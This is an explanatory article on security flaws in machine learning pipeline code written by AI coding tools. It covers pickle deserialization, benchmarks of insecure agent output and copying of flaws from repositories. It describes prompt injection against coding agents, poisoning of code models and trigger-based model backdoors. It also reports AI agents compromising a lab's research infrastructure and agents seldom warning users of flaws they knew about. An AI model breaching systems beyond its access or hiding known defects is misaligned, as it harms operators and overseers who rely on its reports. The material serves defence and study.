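# Security vulnerabilities in machine learning code written by generative AI

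## How machine learning code is built and run, and where AI tools now write it

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training produces a model, a large set of numbers (parameters) that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. The ordinary code and configuration that prepare the data, train and store the model, and serve its predictions make up the machine learning pipeline. Generative AI tools now write and edit much of this pipeline. They use large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text and code from huge amounts of existing text and code. Some of the code they produce contains vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a system do something its owner did not allow.

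### A small project from download to serving

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop receives photographs from customers who say that their parcel arrived broken. The shop wants an image classifier to sort the photographs into "damaged" and "intact", so that it can refund clear cases automatically. One employee builds the classifier in Python.

The work begins with a script that downloads public photographs of boxes from a list of web addresses, unpacks them, and adds the shop's own customer photographs from a storage bucket, which is a rented folder in the cloud. An AI tool will write the whole script from a one-sentence request, including details the employee didn't think to specify, such as how the script logs in to the bucket, where it puts unpacked files, and whether it checks what it downloaded. People also skip that check. ImageNet, the picture collection used to train a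 generation of image classifiers, links to images on other people's websites. In the talk *Building security around ML* (AI Engineer, 2024), Andrew Davis of the security company HiddenLayer used ImageNet to show what can go wrong when the domains behind such links expire. The ImageNet workflow also lacked a checksum for each image, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes that reveals any change. The expected checksum has to come from a trusted list, according to AI Engineer's (2024) notes on the talk, because anyone who replaces a file can also replace a checksum stored beside it.

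Next comes the training code. It rarely starts from nothing. It downloads a model that somebody else trained on general photographs, usually from a model hub such as Hugging Face, and adjusts that model to the shop's two labels. The adjustment repeats one small step many thousands of times:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L measures how wrong the model's answers are on a batch of photographs, ∇L gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A configuration file holds the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the location of the bucket and sometimes its password. The AI tool writes the loop, the configuration file and the command that starts the job on a rented machine with graphics processors (GPUs).

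The script periodically saves the parameters to disk, using one line of code that also sets the file format. Several common formats are based on pickle, Python's built-in storage format, which can run code when a program loads the file. If the employee doesn't choose a format, the script uses whichever one is in the AI tool's generated code.

Packaging turns the finished model into something another computer can run. A Dockerfile, the recipe for a container image, bundles the program with everything it needs, and a second file lists the libraries to install from PyPI, the public package index for Python. The AI tool picks the libraries and their versions, the base image they are installed on, and the user account that runs the program. In the last step, serving, a small web service loads the model, accepts a photograph and returns a label with a score. Its settings determine who can connect,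 whether callers must log in and how large an upload can be. An AI tool writes these settings too, often in the same session.

*Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that research and infrastructure code was the largest category of output from its researchers' coding agents in January 2026. That category had grown by August, as had technical help and the monitoring of training runs. OpenAI later estimated that the agents completed 79% of monitoring tasks without human help but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model on new inputs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). We can infer little about the shop from either figure, because serving one of the world's largest models is far harder than answering a few requests an hour,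 and because both figures measure whether the agent finished the task, which it can do while leaving the result insecure.

### What sets this code apart from other software

Anyone who has run a website would recognise most of these files and most of the mistakes people can make in them, but a few things are different.

The machine learning pipeline routinely takes in large files from strangers. Ordinary software also depends on strangers' libraries, but developers know that a library they install is code. A downloaded model looks like data, though in some formats it is also a program.

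Training jobs also have unusually broad access. The shop's job needs credentials for the customer photographs, for the place where finished models go and perhaps for an account that can rent more GPUs, which are expensive. Anything that runs inside the job can use those credentials. Large laboratories have the same exposure on a larger scale. On 20 July 2026, after the discovery that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service its training ran on, and brought it back with significant additional restrictions. No outside attacker was mentioned, but the agents had got into the kind of environment where a pipeline's credentials and hardware are both available.

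The employee's first script was an experiment on a laptop, with the password typed into the file and the web service open to any caller because that made testing quicker. If the experiment works, the same script tends to become the job that retrains the model every week. Because nobody decides that it is now production software, it doesn't get the review that production software would.

A patient reviewer can work out what a conventional program will do by reading it. A machine learning model's source code describes how it was trained, but its behavior also depends on the parameters it learned. ResNet-50, a common starting point for image classifiers, has about 25 million parameters, and no one can read a rule out of them. If a trained classifier labels every parcel with a certain sticker "damaged", a reviewer won't find that rule in the source code.

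### Assistants, agents and how much they write

A coding assistant proposes code for a person to accept or reject, while a coding agent reads a repository, edits files, runs commands and installs software by itself. Both use LLMs. The tools around the model make it an agent, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes these tools as interfaces for reading and editing code, together with access to the command line. The output of each command goes back into the model's input, so the agent can build the program, see an error, change the code and try again. The work often ends in a pull request, a set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or refuse. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) traces this process from a plain-language request through code,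 tests and bug fixes.

The important point for security is when a person can review what the tool does. An assistant's suggestion has no effect until someone accepts it, whereas an agent may have already installed a library or run a downloaded script by the time its pull request appears. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) adopts earlier researchers' description of software as moving from human-authored and agent-assisted to agent-authored and human-reviewed.

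AI generates 75% of new code at Google (2026), up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approve it. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, of whom 68% used coding agents daily at work.

The evidence from public repositories is more mixed and depends heavily on which ones a researcher counts. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked for traces that agents leave, such as configuration files and signatures on commits (saved sets of changes). They found agent use in 72% to 76% of 12,794 projects started after August 2025, and in 26% to 33% of 127,670 older ones. All the projects had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and a new project that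 relies on agents may reach those thresholds sooner than one that doesn't. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that most repositories on GitHub still show no trace of an agent. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents had opened 9,428 of 220,612 closed pull requests (about 4%) in 489 popular Python projects, even though the researchers had picked projects where agents were known to be active. Their data end in November 2025, just before the steep rise that Robbes and colleagues observed in early 2026.

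All such counts are probably too low, because many agents leave no signature. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 28,154 commits by Anthropic's agent Claude Code by searching for its account name, and 850,157 by also searching commit messages. Across the more than 180 million repositories in its census, the agents it could detect were making over 320,000 commits a month by April 2026.

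None of these studies isolates training code. Robbes and colleagues come closest, finding that projects labelled with AI topics are heavily over-represented among the newer agent users, but many of those projects build agents and coding tools and train no models. Jupyter notebooks, which many researchers use to write their experiments, appeared in only 29 of the new agent-using projects, a smaller share than among the older ones. So a team that trains a classifier in 2026 very likely uses an AI tool to write part of the pipeline, but nobody has measured how much.

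### Lones's warning

In April 2026, the journal *Patterns* published *Pitfalls and risks of generative AI in machine learning*, a tutorial by Michael Lones, a computer scientist at Heriot-Watt University. Lones separates four uses of generative AI: as a component inside a pipeline, as the designer of a pipeline, as a source of synthetic data and as an analyst of results. AI-written pipeline code belongs to the second. In a newsletter post about the article, *GenAI in machine learning*, Lones wrote that generative AI "dramatically expands the attack surface", the number of places where an attacker can try to get in, and called using LLM-written code particularly risky because it can open up "all manner of vulnerabilities".

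In Heriot-Watt University's *Study warns cost-cutting use of generative AI could increase cyber-attack risks*, Lones says that several uses of LLMs within one system can interact in ways that are unpredictable and hard to understand, and that the risks compound further when the LLM is an agent. Suppose the shop has one LLM label the photographs, write the training code and summarise the test results. If the LLM makes an error in the labels, no independent step is left to catch it. Lones advises keeping such uses few and simple, especially where people's lives or livelihoods are at stake. Much of the article is about bias, opacity and legal compliance. Lones gives reasons to expect problems in LLM-written code, but experiments are needed to show how often they occur.

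### Three routes to a vulnerability

A flaw can get into AI-written code because the tool makes a mistake on its own, because misleading input causes the mistake, or because someone has tampered with the tool. The faulty line may look the same in each case, but the cases differ in how much an attacker has to control beforehand.

When the tool makes a mistake on its own, an attacker can exploit it without controlling the tool or knowing that an AI wrote the code. The attacker only has to find the flaw and reach it, for instance by uploading a crafted file to the shop's web service. Existing code can prompt such errors. In tests on general software, not training code, Sun and colleagues found that agents wrote vulnerable code more often when similar code elsewhere in the repository was already insecure. They did not study what happens when someone plants the insecure code on purpose, but noted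 that this would exploit the same mechanism.

An attacker can deliberately introduce a vulnerability by misleading the AI tool that writes the code. To do this, the attacker has to control some text or code that the tool will read during its work, such as a web page, a bug report, or a model description on a hub. This is easy to do, since anyone can publish a model description. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which the planted text works as an instruction to the tool. Willison (2025) reported that when OpenAI gave its Codex agent internet access in June 2025, it left the feature off by default, and its documentation listed prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets among the risks. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) quotes a judgement that no agentic system in existence was secure against such attacks. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla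 (2026) notes that AI systems can misbehave badly with no adversary present, but an adversary can construct an input that produces a specific result. An attacker can therefore place a flaw where it is useful to them, rather than relying on the tool's unaided mistakes.

Tampering with the tool itself requires more access, because the attacker must reach its LLM's training data, the LLM's parameters, or the software and settings that deliver the tool to users. *Vulnerabilities introduced by LLM through code suggestions* (Panichella, 2024) describes attackers who hide flaws in the training data so well that human reviewers might find them only with considerable effort. The attacker also gains more, because one successful attack can affect everyone who uses the tool.

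Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, used a similar classification with one fewer category. Their three categories were models that generate insecure code, models that are open to attack and manipulation, and later effects such as flawed code feeding back into the training of new models. Splitting the second category is worthwhile because the defences differ. A team can restrict what its agent reads, but it can do very little about what its supplier's LLM learned from.

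### What the attacker gains

Whatever the route, the attacker wants one of three things, and the ability to run code is usually the most valuable because it leads to the other two. Someone who can run commands on the shop's training machine can use its GPUs at the shop's expense, read the credentials stored there, and access whatever those credentials unlock.

The second risk is theft of the customer photographs and the model file. The photographs show address labels and the insides of homes. The model file is valuable because it contains the result of all the labelling and computing, and because a thief can test photographs against a private copy until one fools the model. The thief may not need to run code on the shop's machines. If the AI tool wrote a setting that leaves the storage bucket public, the thief can download the files with a web browser.

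The third possibility, altering the model, hardly exists in other software. Someone who can change the training photographs, their labels, the training code or the saved file can make the classifier label any photograph that contains a small blue sticker "damaged", and then collect refunds. The classifier performs as before on every other photograph, so the shop's accuracy tests don't reveal the change.

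That sticker is an example of a model backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. A code backdoor is hidden program code that gives an attacker access to a system, such as a few lines in the web service that accept a secret password. Because a code backdoor exists as text, a reviewer or a scanning program has at least a chance of finding it. A model backdoor is stored in the parameters, so every copy of the model file contains it, even if the code that runs the model is clean. An attacker who gets in through a code backdoor can create a model backdoor by relabelling photographs before the next training run. If the shop later finds and deletes the malicious lines, the attacker loses access to the machine, but the classifier keeps granting refunds for blue stickers until someone replaces it or trains the behaviour out.

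## Why AI tools write insecure machine learning code, and how often

AI coding tools write vulnerable code even when no one has misled or tampered with them, for three main reasons. First, their LLMs learned from public code that contains many vulnerabilities. Second, developers train and test the LLMs mostly on whether their programs work, and users seldom mention security in their requests. Third, the tools copy code from the repository they are working in, including its flaws. Controlled experiments support the third reason, while the evidence for the first two is less direct. Very little of the evidence for any of the three comes from machine learning code.

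### Insecure examples in public code

An LLM learns to write code by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of existing files. If most public scripts save models with pickle, a pickle call becomes the most likely continuation when somebody asks for a script that saves a model. This training favours common habits, even if they are dangerous. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) say that suppliers may strip passwords and some known insecure patterns from the training data, but treat some vulnerable code in it as inevitable.

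Public machine learning code contains many insecure practices that AI tools can learn. The AI Red Team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, a group that probes AI systems for weaknesses, examined about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that people had run on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, between April 2020 and August 2023. The team used TruffleHog, a scanner that finds passwords and access keys and checks whether the keys still work, and found more than 140 unique live credentials for services such as OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub. It then ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, with 162 rules, some written for machine learning.

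Insecure deserialization was the most common risk. The team found over 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through the pandas, joblib and NumPy libraries. A malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code as it loads. Scripts imported the pickle module directly almost 5,000 times and ONNX, a safer format for models, nine times.

These counts amount to about one live credential per 25,000 files and 13 pickle loads per 1,000 files. The rates are rough because Kaggle keeps old versions of each notebook, so many of the files are near copies. NVIDIA's team also thought that only a subset of its findings were exploitable, and warned that a rule set with many deserialization rules will produce many deserialization findings. It found no scripts that loaded a model from a source that would be easy to hijack in transit. Kaggle is also unusual because it supplies the data, runs the code in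 a disposable environment and rewards speed. But the team also found hard-coded credentials and the same range of problems in over 300 highly ranked machine learning repositories it examined on GitHub.

An LLM can learn insecure practices from code that was safe in its original setting. A Kaggle competitor who loads a pickle file from the organisers in a throwaway environment risks little. The LLM learns the line of code without that context and may write it into the shop's training job, where the file comes from a stranger and the machine holds the credentials for the customer photographs.

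Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues, in *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, studied code that gets more care, from 278 active open-source projects with at least ten contributors each. All the projects use supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples, as the shop does. The researchers ran Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python, on 36,022 scripts, read the flagged code to discard false alarms, and assigned what remained to CWE types. They counted 3,964 weaknesses in about 8% of the scripts. A third of the weaknesses were "use of potentially dangerous function", which covers loading a pickle file, and 24% of all weaknesses were in scripts connected with training.

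That total overstates the number of vulnerabilities. The mapping assigns every hard-coded password to two CWE types, so each one is counted twice. Some of the paper's examples also look harmless. The "hard-coded password" in its table is the marker a language model uses for an unknown word, and its example of a weak random number generator picks colours.

People wrote nearly all the code in both studies, so it provides a human baseline as well as a sample of what LLMs learn from. Neither study traces a particular flaw from a public file to an AI tool's output. Other experiments show that the examples a model learns from affect the security of the code it writes. Morkonda and colleagues cite work by Cotroneo and colleagues in which a small amount of planted bad code made a model significantly more likely to write vulnerable code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes an experiment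 in which researchers steered a small code model with examples of security fixes and raised the share of secure programs it wrote from 59% to 92%.

### Training and tests that reward working code

After an LLM has learned from existing files, its developers usually train it further by setting it tasks and rewarding success. For programming tasks, the obvious thing to reward is passing a test. Suppose the shop's test for its web service uploads a photograph and checks that a label comes back. One version of the service saves the photograph under whatever file name the caller supplies. Another first removes anything in the name that would put the file outside the upload folder. Both versions pass and earn the same reward, so this training does not favor the safer one. If the extra step ever makes the service reject a legitimate photograph, the training can even favor leaving that step out.

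*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of code that works but is unsafe. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had to write the password check for Django, a widely used web framework. A careful version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. It checked passwords correctly, but an attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames existed.

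The example comes from SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 programming tasks by Zhao and colleagues. For each task, they took a real Python project from just before a vulnerability was fixed, deleted the feature that contained the vulnerability, and had an agent write the feature again. The request described only what the feature should do. They used the original functional tests to check whether the new code worked, and security tests from the fix to check whether it repeated the vulnerability.

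Their results suggest that better programming doesn't automatically bring better security. With one agent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.1% of tasks, compared with 18.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet on tasks that every tested model could solve, only 21.4% of the newer model's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of the older model's, averaged over three agents. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), an extension of SusVibes by a company that sells security tools, contains a similar case. In the Cursor coding tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each produced working code in 84.9% of tasks, but the code was both working and secure in 24.0% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 11.2% for Opus 4.6.

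A one-sentence request like the shop employee's adds to the problem because it leaves the security details to the tool. Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to build the same web application, including logins, file uploads and administrator controls, without specifying any security settings, then ran 33 exploit tests on the result. Both agents scored between 92% and 96% when they used FastAPI, a Python framework, and between 73% and 75% when they used Next.js, a JavaScript one. About half of the difference came from checks that FastAPI supplies automatically, and the rest came from weaker code that the agents wrote themselves when those checks were absent. So when a request doesn't specify security, the result depends a good deal on the defaults of the library the tool picks. Ong and Vikati tested only two products on two code bases, so their results are weak evidence about other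 frameworks.

### Copying from the surrounding repository

An agent reads the repository before it writes, and developers generally want new code to match the old. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured how much flaws in existing code reduce the security of the code agents add. They gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the surrounding code, so they could attribute any difference in the results to it.

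The experiment had two versions. In the first, an agent had to build a web application's backend, the part that runs on the server, in a repository that already held up to five finished applications. There were 96 tasks, covering 24 applications in four programming frameworks each. The neighbouring applications were unrelated to the new one, and the agent could finish without looking at them. Each neighbour came in a repaired and a vulnerable version, both of which worked. In a third condition, the agent worked with no neighbours. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM 5.3.

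The second version used five established C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed code where a memory-safety flaw (an error that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't) had once occurred, and the agent had to replace it from a short description. There were 20 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check, and in the other it didn't. The researchers also tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on these tasks.

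Their measure counts an attempt only if the code works and contains none of the flaws that the tests look for:

pass^sec(C) = average over tasks t and attempts y of ∏_v [pass_t(y) × sec_t,v(y)]

C is the condition, for example "insecure neighbours". The term pass_t(y) is 1 if the attempt works and 0 if it doesn't. For each type of flaw v that could occur in the task, sec_t,v(y) is 0 if the tests find that flaw and 1 if they don't. The symbol ∏ multiplies the results together, so a single zero makes the attempt count as zero.

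Take two invented tasks with three attempts each. An upload service could contain two types of flaw and a report service only one.

| Attempt | Works | No access to other folders | No missing login check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upload 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Upload 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Report 1 | 1 | 1 | does not apply | 1 |
| Report 2 | 1 | 1 | does not apply | 1 |
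| Report 3 | 1 | 0 | does not apply | 0 |

The upload service scores 1/3 and the report service 2/3, so their average, pass^sec, is 50%. Five of the six attempts work, and three of those five are secure, so the secure share of working code is 60%. If insecure neighbouring code led the agent to repeat its flaw in the first upload attempt, pass^sec would fall to (0 + 2/3)/2 = 1/3, a drop of about 17 percentage points.

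In the real backend tasks, insecure neighbours lowered the score by an average of 3.4 points compared with no neighbours. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Each model made 288 attempts per condition, so 3.4 points is only about ten attempts. But the score fell for all three models, and when the researchers told agents to follow the existing style, the effect grew as the number of neighbours rose from one to five. Secure neighbours raised the score by an average of 4.4 points.

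In the C and C++ projects the gap averaged 35.4 points and ranged from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91% when the similar code was secure and 42% when it wasn't. These tests compared insecure surrounding code with secure surrounding code and had no baseline without any, because an agent can't fill in missing FFmpeg code without the rest of FFmpeg. The comparable figure for the backend tasks is therefore 7.8 points, which adds the harm from insecure code to the help from secure code. The C and C++ gap is still much larger, probably because the agents had to use the surrounding code to finish. The researchers also chose places where similar code existed elsewhere in the project, which was true for only 253 of the 804 flaws they searched. The effect should be smaller in a project with nothing similar to copy. "Works" is also a looser standard here, since it means only that the project builds.

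Agents mostly copied flaws that fitted the new task. When the neighbours contained only flaws that couldn't occur in the new application, its security changed little and in no consistent direction. When a matching flaw was present, the largest increases were in poorly protected credentials, access to files outside the intended folder, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. NVIDIA's team repeatedly found credentials typed into scripts in machine learning code.

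The wording of the request changed how much the agents copied. Telling them to follow the existing structure and style doubled GLM 5.3's backend loss, from 4.5 to 9 points, and widened the C and C++ gaps to between 39 and 55 points. Many teams would consider this ordinary request good practice. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code returned Opus 5 to its score without neighbours but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, so the agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code instead of avoiding only the insecure parts. A general reminder to follow security best practices raised scores overall. With either the warning or the reminder, all five models still had C and C++ gaps of 11 to 32 points.

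The agents could often identify the flaw they had just written. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C and C++ code from three of the models and asked each model whether its code contained any bugs. On average, the models named the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked why the model had written the code that way, and 76.5% of the explanations cited a similar flaw elsewhere in the repository. A later explanation may not describe what produced the code, so the comparison between secure and insecure surroundings is better evidence of copying. Unless asked, the agents rarely warned the user. Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable code and Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

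This suggests that the shop's first experiment on the laptop can affect the security of its later code. If the employee's original script contains the storage password and loads models with pickle, an agent that later writes the weekly retraining job has both practices as examples to follow. Each copy the team accepts becomes another example for the next task. This extrapolates from tests on general software, and the seven types of web flaw in the backend tasks did not include insecure deserialization.

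### How often current tools write exploitable code

The most informative benchmarks run the generated program and attack it. A successful exploit proves that the program has a flaw, but these benchmarks tend to miss flaws because an untested attack might have worked. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used an LLM-based system to generate new exploits for an existing benchmark, and these flagged more programs as insecure than the human-written ones had. The researchers checked all 71 generated security tests by hand and found only one that was unsound.

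In that existing benchmark, BaxBench, a model writes a complete web backend. When BaxBench appeared in 2025, exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a lower rate from a small test, which used 28 BaxBench tasks with no mention of security. Of the 26 programs that worked, 17 withstood every exploit. In two further runs with a coding agent, 16 of 23 and 18 of 24 working programs withstood them all. Exploits therefore succeeded against roughly a quarter to a third of the working programs in each run.

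The rates are worse on tasks taken from real projects. The best agent in the original SusVibes tests, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57% of tasks and code that was also secure in 11.8%. The newest results come from Endor Labs' extended version of SusVibes, which draws on 108 Python projects. The four September scores below are from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), and the older ones are from the company's earlier table. The last column is the secure rate divided by the working rate.

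| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
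| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |

On these tasks, more than half of the working code from the strongest models tested was insecure, even though the agents had instructions to follow security best practices. The percentages are consistent with a total of 179 scored tasks, attempted once each, so Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra in secure code by only five tasks, and the ranking at the top means little. The surrounding tool also matters. Claude Opus 4.8 solved about as many tasks in Cursor as in Claude Code, but its code was both working and secure in 20.7% of tasks in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code.

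Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that agents need help with security, but it publishes its method and tries to correct for one problem that would otherwise inflate the models' scores. All the vulnerabilities are public, so an agent can sometimes recover the official fix from the project's history or from its training data. The company searches for such cases and gives no credit for them. It removed 38 for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

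The choice of tasks explains much of the difference between these benchmarks. SusVibes includes only tasks where a developer once wrote a vulnerability, so its rates don't measure how much of all AI-written code is insecure. BaxBench uses ordinary web applications and gives milder results. Ong and Vikati's scores are milder still, partly because they credit an application for each attack it withstands, while BaxBench counts a program as insecure after one successful exploit.

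### Newer models and human programmers

Many claims about insecure AI code come from an early test of GitHub's Copilot, in which Pearce and colleagues found a vulnerability in about 40% of the code it suggested. Copilot was then built on a GPT-3 model, so the figure does not apply to code written by a 2026 agent.

Newer models write fewer of these flaws. In Endor Labs' tests, the share of working code that was secure rose from 13% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 42% with Fable 5.1, both running in Claude Code. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 14.5 points to the working rate and 14.0 to the secure rate, a much larger proportional gain for security. This weakens Zhao and colleagues' conclusion from the Gemini models that training improves function and leaves security behind, though it may have been true of the models of 2025. Copying insecure code has proved harder to fix. In the ETH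 Zurich experiment, insecure surrounding code lowered the scores of the two newest models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by at least 25 points each.

People write the same flaws. SusVibes includes only tasks where a human's original code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so human programmers score 100% for function and 0% for security. Fable 5.1 writes secure code in 36.9% of these tasks, each time avoiding a mistake that a person made. This does not show that the model is safer than people, because the benchmark leaves out all the features that people got right the first time.

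Studies that tried to compare people and AI tools on the same work disagree. Morkonda and colleagues summarise three. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one, and also found misplaced confidence in the security of AI-written code. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference in tasks that involved low-level C programming. Asare and colleagues found that LLMs performed about as well as people. Livshits cites a fourth study, by Chong and colleagues, in which static analysis found more security issues in GPT-4o's C solutions than in human ones, by 11.2% for one set of programming problems and 7.1% for another. All four studies used models that are now several generations old, so they don't show whether a current agent introduces more or fewer flaws than a competent programmer.

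Even if AI-written code had the same number of flaws per thousand lines as human-written code, AI agents would produce more flaws in total because they can write in an afternoon what would take a person weeks. Sun and colleagues note that developers are reviewing a shrinking share of this code, so more of the flaws would be in code that no one has checked.

### The missing measurements on machine learning code

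None of these benchmarks involves attacking a training pipeline that an agent built, and a search found no published studies that do. SusVibes comes nearest, because its projects cover ten fields that include AI and data science. Zhao and colleagues report results by field for one category, broken access control. In that category, none of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions in AI or data science projects was secure, while 50% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were secure in AI and 16.7% in data science. These percentages come from too few tasks to support a general rate, and access control in an AI project may not involve training code.

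*Navigating Pitfalls* (Kumar, Lones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four LLMs could spot scientific errors, rather than security flaws, in machine learning code. The Python samples contained common mistakes, such as testing a model on data used to train it. Every LLM missed more than half of the mistakes. They did worst on those early in the pipeline, especially ones that let information about the test data leak into training. Kumar and colleagues think it highly probable that LLMs' training data contains many examples of incorrect machine learning code. Researchers explain insecure code the same way. The LLMs tested are now old, and a model that misses a statistical error may still detect a dangerous file format.

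The existing rates therefore apply best to the shop's web service, which accepts uploads and checks logins much like the programs in BaxBench. If nobody mentions security, a reasonable first guess is that roughly a quarter to a third of working versions would have an exploitable flaw. No comparable figure exists for the script that downloads and unpacks photographs, the code that loads a stranger's model, the Dockerfile or the settings of the storage bucket. The rate for these could be higher, since pickle and credentials typed into the code are common in the public examples, or lower where a library's defaults prevent the mistake, as FastAPI's did in Ong and Vikati's test. To find out, researchers would have to give current agents ordinary requests for such files, test the results against malicious models and datasets, and have human programmers do the same tasks.

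## Code that loads models and data from untrusted files

The shop's training code begins by loading a stranger's model. If the file uses a pickle-based format, loading it also runs any code stored inside, with the permissions of whoever started the job. When an AI tool writes the line that loads the file, whether that code can run often depends on a single argument.

### How a pickle file runs code

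Pickle can store almost any Python object because it stores a recipe for rebuilding the object. The recipe is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine that comes with Python. The machine works on a stack, a pile of objects where each instruction adds, removes or combines things at the top. In Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment*, the security company traced the instructions for a short list that holds the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary linking 3 to 4. Slightly simplified, the machine builds the list like this:

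| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| EMPTY_LIST | Adds an empty list | empty list |
| MARK | Adds a marker | empty list, marker |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 1 | empty list, marker, 1 |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text "2" | empty list, marker, 1, "2" |
| EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | empty list, marker, 1, "2", empty dictionary |
| BININT1, twice | Adds the numbers 3 and 4 | empty list, marker, 1, "2", empty dictionary, 3, 4 |
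| SETITEM | Stores 4 in the dictionary under 3 | empty list, marker, 1, "2", dictionary |
| APPENDS | Moves everything above the marker into the list | finished list |
| STOP | Returns the top item to the program | |

None of these instructions can do any harm, and the machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. The danger comes mainly from two other instructions, GLOBAL and REDUCE. GLOBAL imports a Python module by name and puts a named function or class from it on the stack. REDUCE calls that function or class with arguments taken from the file and puts the result on the stack. GLOBAL can be dangerous even without REDUCE, because importing a module runs code in it.

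Harmless model files also need pickle's instructions to call functions. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class for tensors, the tables of numbers that hold a model's parameters. When a program saves a tensor, pickle writes down the name of a function that can read the numbers back in, and when a program loads the file, pickle calls that function. An attacker can instead name a function that passes commands to the operating system. Pickle calls it during loading, so inspecting the model afterwards is too late to prevent the attack.

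An attacker can add instructions to a pickle file while leaving the original ones in place. Trail of Bits added a harmless command to a pickle file, and loading the file printed a message and then returned the original object unchanged. A model file altered this way can likewise run the attacker's command and then classify photographs as accurately as before.

Kellas and colleagues date public warnings about pickle to 2011, and Python's documentation includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust." When Trail of Bits raised its concerns with the maintainers of PyTorch, the library that most training code uses, they replied that users were responsible for checking where a model came from, but PyTorch later changed how it loads files by default.

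### Four ways to load a file

PyTorch's usual loading function, torch.load, uses Python's full unpickler when its weights_only argument is False. When the argument is True, it uses a restricted loader that raises an error on anything outside a short list of allowed functions and classes. PyTorch added the argument in version 1.13, with False as the default. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that True would become the default from version 2.6, following warnings that began in version 2.4.

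The same call to torch.load without the weights_only argument is unrestricted in PyTorch 2.5 and restricted in 2.6, so a reviewer has to know which version the Dockerfile installs. The Kaggle files that NVIDIA's team examined all date from before the change, so training an LLM on such code exposes it to many examples written for the old default.

Datasets can carry the same risk. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays of numbers, saves plain numerical arrays without pickle, but it needs pickle for arrays of arbitrary Python objects, such as lists of different lengths. Its load function raises an error on such an array unless the caller sets allow_pickle=True, which was the default before 2019. If the shop's employee downloads a file of labels that won't load, adding that argument will usually remove the error, but it will also let the file run code.

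The joblib library, a common way to save scikit-learn models, also uses pickle. Its load function, joblib.load, has no restricted mode equivalent to weights_only. Pickle data can also reach a program over a network connection between servers, depending on how the team configures them.

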